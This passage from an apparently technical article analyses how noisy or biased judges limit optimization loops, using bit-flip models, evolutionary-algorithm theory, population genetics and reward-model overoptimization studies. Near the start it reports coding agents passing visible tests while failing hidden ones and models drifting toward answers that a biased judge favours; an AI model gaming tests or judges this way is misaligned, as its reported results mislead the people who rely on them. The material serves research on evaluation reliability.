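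No combination raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than about 4 points on average. Accuracy stayed flat with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and fell with most of the weaker judges, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger of the two models for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5 points, so the judge had limited that model's progress.

Both experiments contradict the idea of a constant bias, and in both the growth slows instead of staying linear. But they measure a share of answers, which has to level off before 100%. A direct test of linear growth would need to track a quantity with no upper limit, such as length, for hundreds of rounds.

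*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests to pass and kept back other tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the program. More rounds of work did not reliably close this gap. Under two of the three search methods, the typical gap grew late in the search. Under the third, which is modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch and keeps the best version, it stayed fairly flat but above zero. Keeping the best version was not always safer, though, because this method produced the largest gap of the three when OpenAI's Codex was the agent.

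In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. Every model favoured its own conversations at every length, but this preference did not consistently grow with the number of turns. The experiment did not use the verdicts to select or revise the conversations.

Bias can also shrink when the judge changes along with the model. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers trained a model in five rounds and retrained its judge before each new round on comparisons of the model's latest answers. The share of biased answers climbed quickly towards 100% in the first three rounds, rose more slowly in the fourth, and largely stopped rising in the fifth. By then, most new comparisons were between two biased answers, so they no longer taught the judge to prefer the bias. But the quality of the answers also improved less.

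## Where a noisy climb stalls

A text can get longer for as long as a loop runs, but many other properties have a limit. For example, a training script has a fixed number of settings, each chosen well or badly. Once most of them are right, most changes do harm. A judge that errs at a constant rate eventually accepts harmful changes as often as useful ones, and more rounds bring no further improvement.

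Biologists and computer scientists have both studied this kind of standstill, but they use the word *drift* differently. In population genetics, drift, or *random drift*, is change that comes from chance alone, for instance because some animals happen to leave more offspring than others, and it favours no direction. In the analysis of algorithms, *Drift Analysis* (Lengler, 2018) defines drift as the expected change per step in the distance to the goal, given the current state. This *expected drift* usually does have a direction.

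### A thousand settings and an unreliable judge

Suppose a program has *n* yes-or-no settings, each with one right value. In every round the agent flips one setting at random, and the judge compares the new version with the old. The judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently each time. Let *w* be the number of settings currently wrong.

The agent picks a wrong setting with probability *w*/*n*, and the judge accepts the correction with probability 1 − *p*. The agent picks a right setting with probability (*n* − *w*)/*n*, and the judge accepts the damage with probability *p*. On average, *w* therefore changes in each round by

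*p* · (*n* − *w*)/*n* − (1 − *p*) · *w*/*n* = *p* − *w*/*n*

This expected drift is zero when *w* = *pn*. On average, the loop reduces the number of wrong settings when it is above *pn* and increases it when it is below, closing 1/*n* of the remaining distance per round. With 1,000 settings and a judge that errs 5% of the time, the loop settles at around 50 wrong settings, and the distance from 50 halves about every 700 rounds (own calculation, like all figures from this model). With a perfect judge, the same agent would correct 500 wrong settings in about 6,800 rounds.

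A stalled loop still accepts changes. At 50 wrong settings, the judge accepts 9.5% of the proposals, half of them corrections and half of them damage. One of the autoresearch runs kept about 10% of its changes, a rate that a loop can reach without making any progress.

Now suppose the judge also has a bias. On a share β of the settings it prefers the wrong value, and picks it with probability 1 − *p*. Those settings end up wrong most of the time, and the total settles at

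*n* · [β(1 − *p*) + (1 − β)*p*]

With β = 2%, 1,000 settings and *p* = 5%, this gives 68. Majority votes reduce only part of it.

| Judgments per comparison | Error rate of the majority | Wrong settings without bias | Wrong settings with 2% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 68 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 21 |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 0 | 20 |

Five independent judgments remove nearly all of the random error, but no number of judgments will correct the 20 settings on which the judge prefers the wrong value.

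A loop that starts below its stall point makes the program worse. If a skilled programmer supplies a version with 10 wrong settings, a loop that uses the biased judge once per comparison will raise that number to about 16 after 100 rounds, 39 after 700 and 65 after 3,000. With five judgments per comparison, the number still rises to 21. A loop with the same judge would greatly improve a version that started with 500 wrong settings.

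A real agent doesn't choose its edits at random. Suppose it is ten times as likely to pick any given wrong setting as any given right one. Without bias, the stall point falls from 50 to about 5. With the 2% bias, it falls from 68 to 18, which is below the 20 that no amount of voting could get below. This happens because the agent keeps proposing the right values for those 20 settings, and the judge sometimes accepts one by mistake. Five votes remove most of these lucky mistakes, so voting makes the result slightly worse in this case, at 20 wrong settings instead of 18.

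Settings also differ in importance. Suppose 100 of them are worth 3 points each, the other 900 are worth 0.1 point each, and the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point. An unbiased judge will then almost never be wrong about the important settings but will be wrong 46% of the time about the minor ones. The loop stalls with about 414 wrong settings, nearly all minor, and scores 42 points below the maximum. A random starting version would score 195 points below it, so the loop recovers almost 80% of the missing points, even though over 40% of the settings are still wrong.

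### Why waiting longer does not help

The number of wrong settings keeps fluctuating after the loop has stalled. With 1,000 settings and the unbiased 5% judge, it typically stays within about 7 of its average of 50, and it is very unlikely to reach zero by chance. In the long run, each setting is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, so all 1,000 are right in 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ of rounds, or about one in 2 × 10²². At ten seconds per round, that is once in about 6 × 10¹⁵ years.

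Even a partial improvement is rare if the program is large. With 100 settings, the loop is at or above half its stall point 12% of the time. With 1,000 settings that falls to 0.005%, and with 10,000 to about 10⁻³⁶.

The *negative drift theorem* shows that such waits are typical of any process that has to move against its expected drift. It requires the expected drift to point away from the goal by at least a fixed amount per step throughout some zone on the way there. It also requires the probability of a jump to fall exponentially with the jump's size. If the zone's width is proportional to *n*, then for some constant *c* > 0, the chance of crossing it within *e*^(*cn*) steps is at most *e*^(−*cn*).

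A simple random walk shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose each step leads towards the goal 40% of the time and away from it 60% of the time. The chance of ever getting one step closer than the starting point is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Each further step closer requires the same success again, so it multiplies the chance by another two thirds. The chance of getting ten steps closer is 1.7%, and for 100 steps it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ (own calculation). Doubling the width of the zone therefore squares the chance of crossing it.

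*Drift Analysis and Evolutionary Algorithms Revisited* (Lengler and Steger, 2016) gives a short proof for the general case. It replaces the position *X*, which grows in the difficult direction, with *e*^(η*X*), where η is a small positive number. Inside the zone, the average of *e*^(η*X*) shrinks by a constant factor per step. Crossing the zone would make *e*^(η*X*) exponentially large. A positive quantity with a small average is rarely that large, so crossings are exponentially rare.

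The settings model meets both conditions. Between 12 and 25 wrong settings, for example, the expected drift adds at least 0.025 wrong settings per round, and no round changes more than one setting. A language model can break the second condition by rewriting a whole program in one round. If one rewrite in a thousand corrects 40 settings together, the loop can jump across the zone. The expected drift will then carry it back to the stall point unless someone stops the loop or saves that version.

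### How often a judge may err

Researchers have proved similar results for OneMax, a standard test problem in which an algorithm must turn a string of *n* bits into all ones. OneMax is the settings model with one as the right value for every setting. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, describe two simple algorithms for it. Random local search flips exactly one bit per round, like the agent in the model. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one offspring, flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, so it changes one bit on average but sometimes several or none.

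With exact scores, the (1+1) algorithm takes a number of rounds proportional to *n* log *n*. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2017), in *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes*, study noise that flips some bits just before scoring. If the noise flips one random bit with probability *p*, the running time stays polynomial (it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*) only while *p* is at most of order log *n* / *n*. Stefan Droste proved this limit in 2004, and Qian and colleagues found the same limit for a kind of noise that can flip several bits at once.

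*Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) cites a more general result, which covers any noise that inverts a comparison with probability at most *c* · ln *n* / *n*, for some constant *c*. The settings model shows where this expression comes from. The share of rounds in which all *n* settings are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*). If *p* = *c* · ln *n* / *n*, this share is about *n*^(−*c*), so the wait for a perfect version is about *n*^*c* rounds. If *p* stays constant, the wait grows exponentially with *n*.

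For 1,000 settings, ln *n* / *n* is 0.7%. The judge's 5% error rate is far above that, but taking the majority of three judgments brings the rate close to it. A perfect version then turns up about once in 1,450 rounds instead of once in 2 × 10²². With five judgments, the version is perfect in 31% of rounds (own calculation). A modest increase in accuracy can therefore make a practically impossible search easy, if the errors are random.

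These running times end when the algorithm first visits the perfect string, but a real loop wouldn't recognise that string. Lehre and Oliveto note that an algorithm can keep a record of the best solution it has found. With noisy scores, that record may hold a version that scored well by luck.

### When repeated scoring helps and when it hurts

Qian and colleagues also analysed an algorithm that scores each string several times and uses the average. If the noise flips one random bit, averaging keeps the running time polynomial for any noise probability, even 1. A later paper, *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018), cites a proof that three scores per string are enough.

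Averaging fails if the noise gives the worse string a higher average score. Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability *q* before scoring. A string of *n* bits with *k* 1s then has an average score of *nq* + *k*(1 − 2*q*). If *q* is 0.6, each additional 1 lowers that average by 0.2 points (own calculation). Scoring more often then makes the algorithm more likely to choose the worse string, just as more votes made the wrong choice more likely for the 20 biased settings.

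The 2018 paper describes a less obvious failure, in which scoring each string too many times stalls the climb. The problem is LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so later bits count only if all the earlier ones are right. The noise flips exactly one random bit before every scoring. The (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time if it scores each string once, polynomial time with about *n*⁴ log *n* scores per string, and exponential time again with *n*⁵ or more.

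With ten bits, for example, the noise always ruins a perfect string, leaving between 0 and 9 leading ones and an average score of 4.5. If only the last bit is wrong, the noise has a one in ten chance of repairing it and producing a score of 10, which raises the average to 4.6. The nearly perfect string therefore scores better on average, by 1/*n* points (own calculation). With a moderate number of scores, the algorithm judges most other comparisons correctly but can still accept the perfect string by chance. With too many, it detects the tiny difference and nearly always rejects that string. In such cases, an intermediate number of judgments works best.

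Another choice is whether to score the incumbent again in each round or keep its old score. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, compared the two on LeadingOnes. The (1+1) algorithm tolerates a constant noise rate if it keeps the old score, but only a rate of order log *n* / *n*² if it scores the incumbent again each round. For 1,000 bits, the latter is about seven noisy scores in a million. For a version that flips one bit per round, their upper limit on the average running time is about *n*² rounds without noise, 1.4*n*² if noise flips a bit in 10% of scorings, and 6*n*² if it flips one in 50%.

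Rescoring does so badly here because a run takes about *n*² rounds, and in any of them noise can give a good incumbent a very low score. The algorithm may then replace it with a much worse candidate. Storing the incumbent's score removes that danger. If the stored score is too high, the algorithm has to wait for a candidate whose true score is that high, which doesn't take long on LeadingOnes.

Antipov and Doerr expect the result to extend to other problems if the changes an algorithm makes vary more than the noise does. Loops with small test sets often don't meet that condition. In the earlier example with 16 test items, the scoring error was about four times the spread of the candidates' true values. An incumbent with a lucky score could then block real improvements for a very long time.

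### Trying more candidates per round

Antipov and colleagues proved that an algorithm can also withstand noise on OneMax by making more candidates per round. Each bit flips with probability *q*/*n* before each scoring, where *q* is a constant, so a fixed share of scores may be wrong. If each round has at least *C* · ln *n* candidates, for a suitable constant *C*, the algorithm can reach the optimum with a number of evaluations proportional to *n* log *n*, the same growth rate as without noise.

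Part of the proof resembles the one-round formula for the winner's curse. If the agent's changes flip an average of χ bits and the noise flips an average of *q*, about χ/(χ + *q*) of a candidate's apparent progress is real.

The method also relies on unchanged copies. When the algorithm flips one bit on average, 37% of the candidates are exact copies of the incumbent. If the noise also flips one bit on average, 37% of those copies get an accurate score, so about one candidate in seven is an accurately scored copy. With 1,000 bits and 97 candidates, the chance that a round has none is less than one in a million (own calculation). The winner's score is therefore almost always at least as high as the incumbent's true value, and the algorithm rarely ends a round with a worse solution.

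Antipov and colleagues ran their experiments on strings of *n* bits, with *n* from 64 to 16,384. When noise flipped a bit in only about 1% of scorings, an algorithm with ln *n* candidates per round was noticeably faster than the (1+1) algorithm even at 64 bits, where ln *n* rounds down to four. With much stronger noise and 14 · ln *n* candidates, the algorithm did about equally well whether it kept the incumbent in the competition or always replaced it with the winning candidate.

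A language model that rewrites a prompt rarely returns it unchanged, so extra candidates don't provide this protection. An agent's owner could imitate the algorithm by entering several copies of the current prompt in each round and scoring them separately.

The type of noise also matters. In these proofs many scores are exactly right, whereas test scores usually contain some error. For normally distributed noise on every score, Antipov and colleagues cite results showing that the (1+1) algorithm keeps its usual speed on OneMax if the variance is at most 1/(4 log *n*), but takes exponential time if the variance is 1. An error with a standard deviation equal to the effect of one bit is thus enough to stall it. In the settings model, errors of that size in both scores make 24% of verdicts wrong, which leaves 240 of 1,000 settings wrong (own calculation).

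### Fixed errors in a search with many dimensions

If each version's score has a small, fixed error, a keep-if-better loop ends with a version nearly as good as the best it has tried. But it may never try a good version, because fixed errors create false summits. Antipov and colleagues mention studies of "frozen" noise, which changes the scores once before the run begins. Random local search and the (1+1) algorithm do poorly on such problems, and so does an algorithm that makes several candidates but keeps the incumbent unless one of them scores at least as high. A variant of that algorithm that always discards the incumbent does well, because it can leave a false summit.

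*Approximately convex optimization* measures how much fixed error a search can tolerate. The algorithm looks for the lowest point of a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl and has no false low points. Turned upside down, the bowl is a hill with a single summit. The algorithm sees only scores that differ from the function's true values by up to Δ, and it must get within ε of the lowest true value.

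Belloni, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing*, showed that this is possible in *d* dimensions if Δ is at most ε/*d*. Simulated annealing can escape shallow local minima because it accepts some steps in the wrong direction, though fewer as the search goes on. The number of evaluations grows roughly as *d*^4.5, which for 100 dimensions is about a billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the errors are random with an average of zero, the algorithm can average them down to the required accuracy, using roughly *d*^7.5/ε² evaluations.

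To see why the number of dimensions matters, suppose a version falls 0.1 short of the best, with the shortfall spread evenly over 100 settings. Correcting one setting gains only 0.001, so a judging error of that size can hide the improvement, even though correcting all 100 would gain 0.1.

A search can do somewhat better by changing many settings at once. Li and Risteski (2016), in *Algorithms and matching lower bounds for approximately-convex optimization*, estimate the slope by averaging scores over random directions, and follow it to the target. They found that the largest tolerable error is of order

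max(ε²/√*d*, ε/*d*)

and that no algorithm can do substantially better in polynomial time. These figures assume a search region with a diameter of 1, in which the true value changes by at most 1 from one end to the other. To get within 0.1 of the best value, the scores must be accurate to about 0.001 in 100 dimensions and 0.0001 in 10,000 (own calculation, ignoring constants). A judge that seems very accurate on individual versions may therefore be too inaccurate to guide a search through thousands of settings.

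The proof that no faster method exists uses an example in which the path to the best point lies in a narrow cone around a random direction. Outside the cone, the scores don't depend on where the cone is. In many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the cone's, so a search of reasonable length will probably never enter it. Judging errors are unlikely to fall in such an unhelpful pattern in practice, so an ordinary judge might guide a search further than the limit suggests.

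*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) considers functions with many hills and valleys and sets a more modest goal of finding a point where no small step offers much improvement. If ε measures how much slope may remain, the largest error that any algorithm making a polynomial number of evaluations can tolerate is of order ε^1.5/*d*. With an exponential number of evaluations, an algorithm could tolerate an error of order ε^1.5, regardless of the number of dimensions. So the scores may contain enough information to find a good version even when no practical search can use it. The paper's main example is a score computed on a finite sample of data, which can have many shallow traps that would disappear with unlimited data.

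### The same limit in evolving populations

Natural selection is also noisy, because an animal's number of surviving offspring depends on luck as well as on its genes. In a population of *N* animals that each carry two copies of every gene, a new mutation starts as one copy among 2*N*. Most new mutations, including many useful ones, soon disappear by chance. A mutation with no effect on survival or reproduction has a 1/(2*N*) chance of *fixation*, meaning that it spreads to the whole population.

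The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out in 1962 how selection changes that chance. Let *s* be the advantage that one copy of the mutation gives an animal, with a negative *s* for a disadvantage. When *s* is small, the mutation's chance of fixation, as a multiple of the chance for a neutral one, is

*S* / (1 − *e*^(−*S*)), where *S* = 4*Ns*

The next table shows what happens, in populations of different sizes, to a mutation that reduces an animal's expected number of offspring by one part in 20,000 (own calculation).

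| Population size | 4*Ns* | Chance of fixation relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 90% |
| 10,000 | −2 | 31% |
| 100,000 | −20 | 0.000004% |

The same harmful mutation is almost neutral in the smallest population but has practically no chance of spreading through the largest. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta argued that many mutations are slightly harmful in this way, so their fate depends on population size. Her *nearly neutral theory* predicts that small populations will accumulate harmful mutations that large ones eliminate.

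The theory also implies a limit on how good selection can make a trait. As a trait improves, the remaining improvements tend to get smaller, until their advantage is no larger than about 1/*N* and random drift outweighs selection. Michael Lynch and other biologists call this limit the *drift barrier* and use it to explain why species with large populations tend to copy their DNA more accurately than species with small ones.

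This barrier closely resembles the stall point. Suppose a site in the DNA has a better and a worse variant, mutation is equally common in both directions, and the better variant has an *S* of 2. Beneficial mutations then fix at 2.31 times the neutral rate and harmful ones at 0.31 times, so in the long run the site has the worse variant 12% of the time (own calculation). A judge that errs on 12% of comparisons would give the same result, and a larger population reduces the error as additional votes would.

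Evolution has a counterpart to the biased judge. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA. Where one chromosome has the letter G or C and the other has A or T, the cell has to repair the mismatch. The repair slightly favours G and C, so the animal passes on those variants more than half the time, whether or not they are useful. Biologists call this *GC-biased gene conversion*.

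The repair bias changes a mutation's chance of fixation in mathematically the same way as an advantage does. If a harmful change from A to G has an *S* of −2 and the repair bias contributes +3, the total is +1, and the mutation fixes 1.6 times as often as a neutral one even though it harms the animals that carry it (own calculation). Part of the mouse gene *Fxy* moved to a region where chromosomes exchange DNA unusually often. It has since changed very quickly, mostly towards G and C, including at positions that alter the protein.

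A larger population does not protect against this bias. With ten times as many animals, both contributions grow tenfold, to −20 and +30, and the harmful mutation becomes fixed ten times as often as a neutral one.

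## When a rising judge score means a falling true value

If a search optimizes hard enough against a learned judge, the judge's score can keep rising while the true value falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization doesn't happen in the one-round model with normal distributions, because a fixed share of the winner's lead is real and testing more candidates always helps a little.

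Most experiments on this effect use *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers to the same question and a judge picks the one it scores highest. This is equivalent to a single round of selection with *n* candidates and no incumbent.

### The first measured curves

Measuring overoptimization requires many true values, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

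As selection got stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the outputs after selection (distribution *P*) and before it (distribution *Q*):

KL = average of ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) ), over outputs *x* drawn from *P*

The divergence is measured in nats. If selection doubles the probability of every output it still allows, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

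For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on *n*. An answer that outscores a share *u* of all possible answers is *n* · *u*^(*n* − 1) times as likely to win as it was to be written, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is 0.19 nats for two answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score's gain follows simple curves in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

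best-of-n: gain = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to data. For best-of-n, α sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and β how soon it bends down. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at

*d* = α / (2β)

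where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), with the gain in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain then peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it is still 1.16, and it falls to zero only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers (own calculation). Best-of-n selection can therefore go well past its peak without losing much of the gain.

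The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it with 60,000. The exact form of the reinforcement-learning curve is less certain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted that curve to methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve described the rise and fall well, but a quadratic in *d*, the same form as the best-of-n curve, did about equally well.

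Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each constant. Independent noise in the proxy produces the winner's curse, which makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score. If the true values and the noise are normally distributed, this noise can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence β, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score started falling only after more selection.

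The gold model was also an imperfect substitute for people. Any mistake it shared with the proxies would have counted as true value in the experiment.

### How much selection a judge's training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, they find that it grows roughly as

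√( min(log *M*, *K*) )

The model assumes that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each question, a random share *p* of those answers is relevant. A selection rule uses the *M* comparisons to pick a relevant answer. Its gain over a blind choice has two limits.

Under a blind choice, the true value of the chosen answer follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Raising its average by *g* requires a KL divergence of at least *g*²/(2σ²) nats from that curve, and shifting the whole curve by *g* achieves this minimum. If selection is limited to a divergence of *K* nats, it can therefore raise the average true value by at most σ√(2*K*).

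The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and contain no information about the rest, so the selection rule can expect only average value from an answer that was never compared. On average, at most 2*pM* of the compared answers are relevant. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 ln(2*pM*)).

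Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain of this order is achievable. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2*M*) answers to rank the whole set, then pick the best of about *e*^*K* relevant ones. For large budgets, the result is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels lower the gain but don't change the form of the law.

More data raises the maximum gain very slowly. If every answer is relevant, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 500 times as many (300,000) support at most 5.2σ, only 37% more. The largest useful KL budget rises from about 7 nats to 13 (own calculation).

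The theorem limits how much selection can raise the true value, but it doesn't imply that the true value will fall. An ideal judge in this model would score each answer at its expected true value, given the comparisons. The answers chosen by that score would, on average, have a true value equal to their score, so selection beyond the useful budget would add nothing but also do no harm. The true value can fall only if the judge infers the wrong expected values from its data, as trained networks do.

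To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any *n*. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √*M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*.

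This is strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square-root form. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square-root form. Over this range of *M*, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of their total rise (own calculation). The square-root form had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues increased *M* by adding new questions, so the larger data sets were also more varied.

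For a loop with a fixed, learned judge, the law means more rounds can't extract information the judge never had. The law is harder to apply when the judge is a general language model, because nobody can say how many comparisons its training was equivalent to. A judge that runs a program gets new information from each run, so *M* doesn't limit it.

### The KL cost of a long climb

Picking the best of four shifts the output distribution by ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats of KL divergence. A loop that does this for 1,000 rounds makes 4,000 judgments and can shift the distribution by up to 636 nats. A single best-of-4,000 selection uses the same number of judgments but shifts it by only 7.3 nats (own calculation).

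The loop selects much more strongly because each round builds on the last winner. Suppose the judge is perfect, proposals are neutral on average with a spread of 1, and good proposals never run out. After 1,000 rounds the loop has gained about 1,030 points, while the best of 4,000 single edits gains about 3.6 (own calculation). The loop can accumulate a judge's errors in the same way, so it can find versions much further from anything the judge saw in training.

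The 636 nats are an upper bound on the divergence for the last version, which is all the loop's owner receives. They measure the divergence for the whole history of a run, compared with a loop that takes one of the four candidates at random. The total is the sum of the divergences from each successive choice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same addition rule for text that a model writes one piece at a time. Many histories can lead to the same last version, so looking only at that version discards information, which can't increase the divergence.

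The divergence along the path can be much larger than the divergence between the final versions. In the earlier example, the program has 1,000 yes-or-no settings and the judge errs 5% of the time. Compared with a loop that accepts changes by tossing a coin, each verdict adds 0.49 nats, so 100,000 rounds add about 49,000 nats along the path. Once the loop has stalled, each setting is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% under coin tosses. The divergence between the final versions is therefore about 495 nats, however long the loop continues (own calculation).

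Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n curve only up to 10 nats, and their formulas don't give a usable prediction at 636 nats, where *d* is 25. With the invented constants used earlier, the best-of-n curve puts the true value about 100 standard deviations below the start, while the reinforcement-learning curve puts it 9 standard deviations above (own calculation).

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it, yet its peak was higher. They point out that some changes to a model's outputs increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour substantially. In a loop that edits text, much of the divergence may come from rewording that doesn't affect quality.

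### Why the highest scores matter most

When selection is strong, the result depends almost entirely on how well the judge ranks the candidates it scores highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues note in *Whether or Where?* (2026) that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A judge can rank most pairs correctly and still be wrong in that 1%. They prove that adding candidates can lower the true value only if, somewhere in the ranking, candidates with higher scores are worse on average than those with lower scores.

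Whether this happens depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. A candidate with an extreme score may have a high true value and a moderate error, or an average true value and a larger error. If larger errors are much rarer than moderate ones, the high true value is the better explanation. The next table gives the chance that an error exceeds a given size for three distributions (own calculation). It also gives the results Gui and colleagues derive by assuming that errors are independent of the true value and that the true value has an upper limit.

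| Distribution of errors | How fast large errors become rarer | True value as candidates are added |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Errors above 4 are 43 times rarer than errors above 3, and those above 6 are 290 times rarer than those above 5 | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 times rarer for each extra unit, at any size | Rises to a plateau |
| Power law, falling as 1/*x*³ | Errors above 101 are only 3% rarer than errors above 100 | Rises at first, then returns to the average |

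Even in the normal case, a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value needs about 32 candidates to make the same progress as a perfect judge with four, and nearly 3,000 to make the same progress as a perfect judge with 16 (own calculation).

The power law is a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a process that accepts everything above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value of the accepted outputs to its level without selection. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is instead independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

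Limiting the KL divergence does not prevent the catastrophic case. Suppose a model's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and training raises that probability to 1/*t*. This adds at least about 1 point to the average score, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013 nats when *t* is 1,000 and about 0.00003 when *t* is one million (own calculation). The model can therefore get a high average score from very rare outputs with enormous errors while staying almost identical to the original.

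Best-of-n can't raise a score this easily, because it can reach rare outputs only by drawing more samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of log *n*. This bound rules out the extreme case, but the true value may still fall.

When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only sequences that raised the score slightly and that the language model would almost never write. Light tails alone should also have kept the gold scores from falling when Gao and colleagues optimized against their proxies, but those scores fell. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on the true value.

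In their simple example, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but it makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on candidates within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero and have light tails. But a score of 6 is much more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a lucky error than from an excellent one, so the highest scores go to mediocre candidates.

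Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both groups are normally distributed. Right answers have the higher average, μ₁ against μ₂, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σ₂ against σ₁. More candidates help at first because of the averages, and later do harm because of the spreads. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

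*n* = exp[ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ]

The turning point is very sensitive to the spreads. If the averages differ by 1 and right answers have a spread of 1, the turning point is about seven candidates when wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, but about 270,000 when their spread is 1.2 (own calculation). Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many maths and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases accuracy rose and then fell as *n* grew, and in others it rose slowly or levelled off.

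Dependence between error and true value isn't always harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the true value. If the two are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the true value, whatever their correlation. The covariance that decides a loop's direction is then always positive. In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, so selection drives the true value towards its minimum. Surprisingly, the true value approaches that minimum faster when the tail is somewhat lighter.

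Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the same Python programming task, answers in the top eighth of the scores were correct less often than the average answer. With one of these six models, accuracy was highest when it chose between two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

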